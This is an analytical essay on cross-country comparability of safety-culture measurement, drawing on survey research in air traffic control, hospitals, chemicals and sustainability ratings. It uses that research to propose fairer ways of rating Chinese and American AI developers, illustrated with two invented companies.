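Hospitals, chemical companies and air traffic services have run the kind of staff survey that AI developers lack, sometimes in a dozen or more countries at once. Researchers then have to work out whether a score of 4 out of 5 in Shanghai means the same as a 4 in Houston. People who rate companies' sustainability or countries' democracy have a similar problem, and political scientists have found some ways to reduce it.

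### Measurement invariance in three steps

Measurement invariance means that equally safe organisations get equal scores in every country. *The measurement equivalence of a safety climate measure across five faultlines* (Xu, Payne and Bergman, 2018) describes the usual test, which has three steps, each depending on the one before.

The first requirement is that the indicators have the same structure, meaning they belong together in the same way in every group. Suppose American developers with good safety habits tend to publish their test results, while Chinese developers publish mainly when they want foreign customers. Publishing would then reflect safety culture in the US but export strategy in China, and no scoring rule could make the total scores comparable.

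An indicator's loading is how much its score rises when the underlying safety culture improves by one point. If loadings differ between countries, a one-point gap in score between two Chinese companies may reflect a larger or smaller difference in culture than the same gap between two American ones.

The last step compares intercepts, which show how easy an indicator is to meet at a given level of safety culture. An indicator can respond equally strongly to safety culture in two countries and still be harder to meet in one of them. Xu and colleagues write that average scores are comparable only when the indicators pass all three steps.

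Unequal intercepts can give two organisations with the same safety culture different scores. Suppose a rater scores organisations on whether staff report problems, whether a manager can stop a launch, and whether the company publishes its test results. The score on each indicator equals the intercept plus the loading times the organisation's true safety culture. Every loading is 1, and two organisations in different countries both have a true level of 6 out of 10. In the first country every intercept is 0, so the organisation scores 6, 6 and 6. In the second country publishing is legally riskier, so the intercept for publishing is −3, while the other two are still 0. The organisation there scores 6, 6 and 3, an average of 5. It would need a true level of 7 to match the first organisation's average of 6.

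A rater who knew that only publishing was harder could drop that indicator or add the three points back. With enough organisations in each country, a statistical test can detect the problem, because publishing scores in the second country would be lower than the other two indicators predict. But if greater difficulty lowered all three indicators by three points there, the scores would look the same as if safety culture were weaker. The test therefore needs at least some indicators that the rater has independent reason to trust.

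The AI Safety Index grades only three Chinese companies, which is too few for this test. Its raters can only ask of each indicator whether it is harder to meet in China for reasons other than safety.

### Safety surveys in European air traffic control

*Safety sans frontières* (Reader, Noort and colleagues, 2015), one of the largest tests of this kind, surveyed air traffic organisations in 17 European countries and analysed answers from 5,176 operational staff and 1,230 managers. The questionnaire had 19 items on six themes, such as incident reporting and managers' commitment to safety. The researchers wrote it for this industry after interviews and workshops with staff in several countries.

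The researchers grouped the countries into four regions and compared managers and operational staff in each. The structure held, and the loadings more or less did too. Forcing the loadings to be equal lowered a standard measure of fit (where 1 is perfect) by 0.011 and then 0.008, against a tolerance of 0.01. Forcing the intercepts to be equal clearly failed, lowering the measure by 0.152. When the researchers required equal intercepts only for managers, the drop was 0.015, which they called borderline.

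Reader and colleagues compared the regional averages anyway. On incident reporting, operational staff averaged 4.08 out of 5 in Northern Europe and 2.26 in Southern Europe. A gap that large probably isn't all an artefact of the questionnaire, but because the test failed, nobody can say how much of it is. They describe the questionnaire as equivalent across countries, which is fair for its structure but overstates how comparable its averages are. They add that a low score doesn't necessarily mean unsafe air traffic control, and that they had yet to find out whether countries can be benchmarked against each other at all.

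Safety scores also varied with national culture. Every safety theme had small to moderate negative correlations with all five cultural traits, which were measured using published country scores. For uncertainty avoidance, a society's discomfort with unfamiliar or ambiguous situations, the correlations across countries ranged from −0.27 to −0.40.

In *The relationship between national culture and safety culture*, Noort, Reader and colleagues (2016) found the same negative link between uncertainty avoidance and safety culture among 13,616 staff in 21 European countries. They warn that benchmarking will keep ranking organisations in countries with high uncertainty avoidance at the bottom, and propose a statistical adjustment that compares each organisation with international norms for its kind of culture.

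Adjustments like this can remove real differences. If discomfort with uncertainty makes controllers reluctant to report their mistakes, the low score is correct, and raising it would hide a danger to passengers. Grading Chinese AI developers against a Chinese norm would create the same problem. With only three Chinese companies in the Index, the norm would mostly be those companies' own average, and the grades would not show a weakness that all three shared.

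This adjustment would do little to help compare China with the United States, because Xu and colleagues class both countries as low in uncertainty avoidance. The two differ on power distance, which is how far people accept and expect inequalities of power. It is high in China and low in the United States.

In *Safety culture and power*, Tear and Reader (2018) studied 13,573 air traffic staff from 21 national providers. Managers rated safety culture more favourably than front-line staff did, and the difference was larger in countries with high power distance. If the pattern extends to China, the gap between executives' and engineers' views may be wider at Chinese AI developers than at American ones. A rater who relies on executives' answers to a foreign questionnaire could then overestimate the Chinese company. The 2015 study's finding that managers' answers are easier to compare across countries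 is also less useful if, as seems possible, managers know least about daily practice.

Reader and colleagues kept the countries anonymous. They reasoned that public pressure over a poor score can lead an organisation to disguise its problems and encourage staff to answer positively. Ratings of AI developers name them all, partly to embarrass the laggards. Naming developers works reasonably well when the ratings are based on published documents, but it would quickly make staff surveys unreliable.

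### Surveys with Chinese and Western staff

Xu and colleagues surveyed 8,790 people at 76 sites of one multinational chemical company. Seven questions measured safety climate, which is roughly how staff currently see the organisation's commitment to safety. The 777 respondents in China averaged 4.11 out of 5, and the 3,361 in the United States averaged 4.00. At face value, the safety climate was slightly better at the Chinese sites.

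The invariance tests don't support that conclusion. When the researchers divided the 19 countries into high and low groups on each of six cultural traits, even the structure did not hold across the groups. Across seven survey languages, the structure held but the loadings did not. The researchers didn't test China directly against the United States, and they couldn't fully separate the effect of language from translation errors. But given these results, a difference of 0.11 is far too small to trust. Chinese answers were also less spread out, which fits earlier findings that people in individualist countries use the ends of a scale more.

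The questions were also not equivalent between managers and their subordinates, or between manufacturing plants and research laboratories. Among 746 university laboratory staff, Keiser and Payne (2018) found that a general safety climate measure was not equivalent across five kinds of laboratory. So comparing organisations within one country can also be difficult. Alibaba's cloud division and a start-up like Moonshot are both Chinese, but they may differ enough to make a shared question unreliable.

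Comparisons of hospital safety culture in China and the United States can reverse from one survey to another. Nie, Mao and colleagues (2013), in *Hospital survey on patient safety culture in China*, gave a translated American questionnaire to 1,160 staff at 32 hospitals. The Chinese answers on whether hospitals avoid punishing people for errors were 60% positive, against 44% in the American data. Wu, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-cultural adaptation and validation of the Chinese version*, gave a revised version of the questionnaire to 1,013 nurses in Shanghai. Answers on the closest equivalent measure were 44% positive in China and 64% positive in the United States.

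Chinese hospitals may have become more punitive in the ten years between the surveys, but the surveys also differed in ways that could explain the results. The revised questionnaire has different items, and the later sample contained only nurses from one city. Nie and colleagues had dropped two themes from the original questionnaire, including how often staff report events, partly because they were "sensitive". In one of their tables, 60% of staff gave the reassuring answer about mistakes being kept in their personnel file, but the counts in another imply at least 79%. Neither study tested whether the questionnaire worked the same way in both countries, and Wu and colleagues confirmed its structure only in the Chinese sample.

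Results vary within China too. On whether staff speak up and question their superiors, the Shanghai nurses' responses were 51.7% positive, compared with 75% in the United States. *Patient safety culture assessment in five public hospitals of Sichuan Province*, a 2025 study, reported 71.2% using the same revised questionnaire. The gap with the United States is therefore about 4 points using the Sichuan data and 23 using the Shanghai data.

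Similar overall scores can also be misleading. *Survey on patient safety climate in public hospitals in China* reports that 15.4% of answers from staff in Shanghai indicated a problem, compared with 15.9% at 69 American hospitals. On fear of shame, the figures were 41.2% in Shanghai and 4.8% at the American hospitals. A rating of AI developers that averaged whistleblowing with technical safeguards could hide a similar difference.

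Some instruments work in more than one country. Barbaranelli, Petitta and Probst (2015) found that a widely used safety climate scale was invariant between Italy and the United States. The direction of a national difference isn't always what a Western rater would expect. *Comparative Analysis of Safety Climate*, a 2020 survey of 515 construction workers and managers in China, Australia and Indonesia, casts doubt on the common assumption that countries with mature regulation have a better safety climate.

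A survey can also be comparable across countries and still measure the wrong thing. *Patient Safety Culture in European Hospitals* combined questionnaires with interviews and observation, and found that staff perceptions sometimes did not match the safety practices the researchers saw. Boskeljon-Horst, a researcher with the Dutch air force, writes that there is little evidence that safety culture assessments predict accidents, and cites a case in which later incidents contradicted the assessment. So even an excellent staff survey at DeepSeek and Anthropic should be one piece of evidence among several.

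### What sustainability ratings show about disclosure

Investors buy ratings of how well companies handle environmental, social and governance issues. Like AI raters, the agencies that produce these ratings rely heavily on what companies publish. *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?* (Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi, 2022) found that the agencies agree less about companies that publish more.

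The link between more disclosure and more disagreement among raters held within the same companies over time, and among companies that new laws had forced to disclose more, so it isn't explained only by controversial companies publishing longer reports. The study's explanation is that disclosure gives raters more to interpret, and they have no shared standard for good performance. Raters disagreed more about outcomes than about policies, and disclosure widened the disagreement about outcomes in particular.

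For AI, this means reviewers' agreement about a developer that discloses little is weak evidence that the grade is right. If seven reviewers all see "Not Mentioned" beside DeepSeek's name and give it an F, they may agree mainly because they all treat blanks as failures. If DeepSeek published fifty pages of test results, the reviewers would probably disagree more, and this would be progress. The Future of Life Institute could check for this pattern by comparing the spread of reviewers' grades for Anthropic with the spread for DeepSeek. It keeps individual grades confidential, but it could publish the spread without naming the reviewers.

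*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' sustainability ratings of the same companies and found correlations between 0.38 and 0.71. To explain why the ratings differed, the study sorted all the agencies' indicators into common categories. About 56% of the divergence came from measurement, meaning that agencies assessed the same category differently. Another 38% came from scope, because some agencies covered topics that others left out. The weights given to each category accounted for only 6%.

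If AI ratings behave like sustainability ratings, raters would gain more by agreeing on what counts as an outside test before release, and on how to treat a company's admission that it had none, than by agreeing on weights. Arguments about AI ratings are often about weights, for example whether information sharing deserves a sixth of the total. The AI Safety Index and Stanford's transparency index treat an admission that there was no outside test in opposite ways, mostly because they differ in scope. An average of the two scores would measure neither safety nor openness.

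Berg and colleagues also found a rater effect, in which an agency that thought well of a company overall tended to score it higher in each category. One cause they suggest is that analysts often specialise in particular companies instead of indicators. An organisation rating AI developers could reduce the effect by having one person grade whistleblowing at all nine developers, working from files with the names removed. This would only partly work, because an expert who reads that a hedge fund in Hangzhou founded a company will know which one it is.

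### Invented cases and shared reviewers

King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, developed a way to correct survey answers when people use the same scale differently. They asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. Chinese respondents reported having more say than Mexican respondents, although Mexican voters had recently voted out a party that had governed for about seventy years.

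The respondents also rated several invented people on the same scale, including a man who had no clean drinking water, could not vote and suffered in silence. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated themselves as having less say than he did. When the researchers measured each self-rating against the same person's ratings of the invented people, Mexico ranked higher.

These invented cases are called anchoring vignettes. With three vignettes, an answer can fall in seven positions: below all three, level with one of them, between two neighbours, or above all three. These positions are comparable across people, even when the raw answers are not, if each respondent applies the same standard to the vignettes as to the real question and all respondents understand each vignette in the same way.

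A panel grading AI developers could use a vignette about a developer that tests its models for bioweapons risks, publishes nothing about the tests, and once delayed a launch for three weeks after a bad result. Suppose one reviewer gives this invented company a C, another gives it an F, and both give DeepSeek a D. The reviewers disagree about DeepSeek even though they give it the same grade, because the first thinks it is worse than the invented company and the second thinks it is better.

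To test whether nationality alone changes a grade, the institute could also send half the reviewers a version in which the company is in Hangzhou and the other half a version in which it is in San Francisco. With seven reviewers the result would be mostly noise, but fifty outside experts could do the exercise in an hour.

V-Dem, a project based at the University of Gothenburg that measures democracy around the world, has a related problem. It relies on thousands of experts, most of whom mainly know one country, and an expert on Norway may score much more harshly than an expert on Belarus. V-Dem therefore asks some experts to score additional countries, and also uses vignettes. A statistical model uses the overlapping scores to estimate how strict and how reliable each expert is. For instance, if the experts who score both countries consistently rate Norway more leniently than the other Norway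 experts do, the model can take that into account.

The AI Safety Index needs this less than V-Dem does, since its reviewers grade all the companies in a domain. Shared reviewers would be most useful for combining the grades of two panels. Suppose a panel in Beijing gives Z.ai a B- and a panel in London gives it a C-. If both panels had also graded Anthropic and Mistral, and the Beijing panel was a full grade more generous each time, the panels would agree about Z.ai. If the Beijing panel was more generous only to Chinese companies, either it knows something about them that the London panel doesn't, or one of the panels is biased, and we couldn't tell which from the scores alone.

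Neither method supplies missing facts. Vignettes can show that two reviewers mean different things by a C grade, but both will still be guessing if DeepSeek has told them nothing.

### A fairer comparison of AI developers

A redesigned rating could combine these fixes with better evidence. Two invented developers, Pine in Hangzhou and Heron in San Francisco, illustrate what would change. The rater scores them on 20 indicators of practice, such as whether they test for bioweapons risks, and 5 of openness, such as whether they publish the results.

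A rater who searches only in English finds that Heron meets 13 of the 20 practice indicators and fails 3, with 4 unseen. Heron also meets 4 of the 5 openness indicators. Pine meets 4 practice indicators and fails 1, with 15 unseen, and meets 1 openness indicator. If the rater counts unseen indicators as unmet and adds the two sets together, Heron scores 17 out of 25 and Pine scores 5. The table shows how the scores change as the method improves.

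| | Heron | Pine |
|---|---|---|
| One score, English search, unseen counted as unmet | 68% | 20% |
| The same score after equal searches in both languages | 68% | 36% |
| Practice alone, as score bounds | 65–80% | 35–90% |
| Practice alone, after confidential access | 70–75% | 55–70% |
| Openness alone | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

First, a researcher who reads Chinese searches Pine's annual report, technical papers, court records and social media posts, and finds three more practices, one more failure and one more item of openness. Heron gets a second search of the same length, which turns up a failure that the first one missed. This step takes perhaps a few weeks of skilled work per developer. Equal effort doesn't guarantee equal results, because Chinese companies post a lot on WeChat, which ordinary search engines cover badly, while American lawsuits produce public records that have few Chinese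 counterparts.

Scoring openness separately from practice has few drawbacks. Pine can no longer lose marks for practice simply because it published little, and Heron still gets full credit for being open. But the rater has to decide which score each indicator counts towards, and some indicators fit both. A safety framework, for example, is both a published document and a set of internal rules, so the rater would have to split it into "has published a framework" and "has set thresholds that can stop a launch". Many readers will also want a single number and will add the two scores together again.

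The rater then reports the lowest and highest possible scores for practice, which also takes little work. Pine definitely has 7 of the practices, and the rater can't see whether it has another 11, so its score could be anywhere from 35% to 90%. That range doesn't show who is ahead, and a headline writer could report that Pine "may be safer than Heron".

Only better access can narrow those bounds much. The rater asks one trusted body in China and one in the United States to inspect the unseen practices in confidence. Each body reports whether an indicator is met and keeps the documents in its own country. Pine can then show a Chinese inspector the details of a hacking test that it couldn't lawfully send to California. The inspector checks 8 of Pine's 11 unseen indicators and finds that 4 are met. Pine declines to show the other 3. At Heron, the American inspector checks 2 of the 3 unseen indicators,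 finds that 1 is met, and is refused access to the third.

Heron is now at least level with Pine, regardless of the results on the four refused indicators. The first method put Heron 48 points ahead, but its true lead on practice is between 0 and 20 points.

Confidential inspection is by far the most demanding step because it needs money, security arrangements and inspectors who understand frontier models, and both governments would probably have to tolerate it. The inspectors should talk to engineers without their managers present, since the two groups answered so differently in the air traffic surveys.

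Trust is the weak point. A Chinese body with enough standing to get into Pine will probably have ties to the state, so foreigners will suspect it of protecting a national champion. Chinese readers will similarly doubt an American body in the Commerce Department. The rater can test for leniency by giving both bodies the same file on an invented company. If one finds 12 practices and the other finds 9, readers will know roughly how far their standards differ. A body could still be strict with the invented company and lenient with the real one, so the rater should also have both inspect a developer from a third country, such as Mistral, if that developer agrees.

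Finally, a panel grades how good the practices are, because counting them would give a serious bioweapons test and a token one equal credit. The reviewers also grade an invented company described in a vignette. Suppose one reviewer gives Pine a D+, the invented company a C- and Heron a B-, and another gives them a C, a C+ and a B. Their grades differ, but both place Pine below the invented company and Heron above it. Writing and piloting good vignettes would take a few weeks, and grading them would take each reviewer an hour or two. The method's weakness is that reviewers may read the same vignette differently. If it doesn't specify whether the company has passed a government assessment, a reviewer in Beijing may assume that it has, and one in London may assume that nobody has checked it.

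### The objection that this rewards secrecy

Critics could fairly say that this effort mostly helps Pine, which caused the problem by publishing so little. The first method gave Pine a strong reason to disclose more. With bounds, Pine can get an upper score of 90% by staying silent, which is higher than Heron can reach after answering most questions. Heron's managers might reasonably question whether disclosing so much was worthwhile.

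The objection is right when a rater has only the bounds, and a rater should never rank developers by their upper bounds. It is weaker once confidential access is available. Pine was given the benefit of the doubt because disclosure might break Chinese law, annoy the regulator or help competitors. An inspector who keeps the documents in China removes most of those risks. If Pine still refuses, the rater can count the refused indicators as unmet, and should do the same for Heron. Pine then gets 55% and Heron 70%.

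Some developers would still refuse inspection for innocent reasons. Pine might fear that a state-linked inspector would pass its methods to a rival or report a minor breach to the internet regulator. Offering a choice of two inspectors, one of them private, would ease such fears but also let a developer pick the more lenient one.

A developer that admits to lacking a practice should also score higher than one that refuses to answer. Neither gets credit for the practice, but the rater can give the first a point for openness. If both scored the same, Pine's lawyers would be right to advise it not to answer.

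Until such inspections exist, the least bad compromise seems to be publishing the bounds and the openness score side by side, with the lower bound first. This gives Pine no credit for practices nobody has seen, without implying that Pine lacks them.
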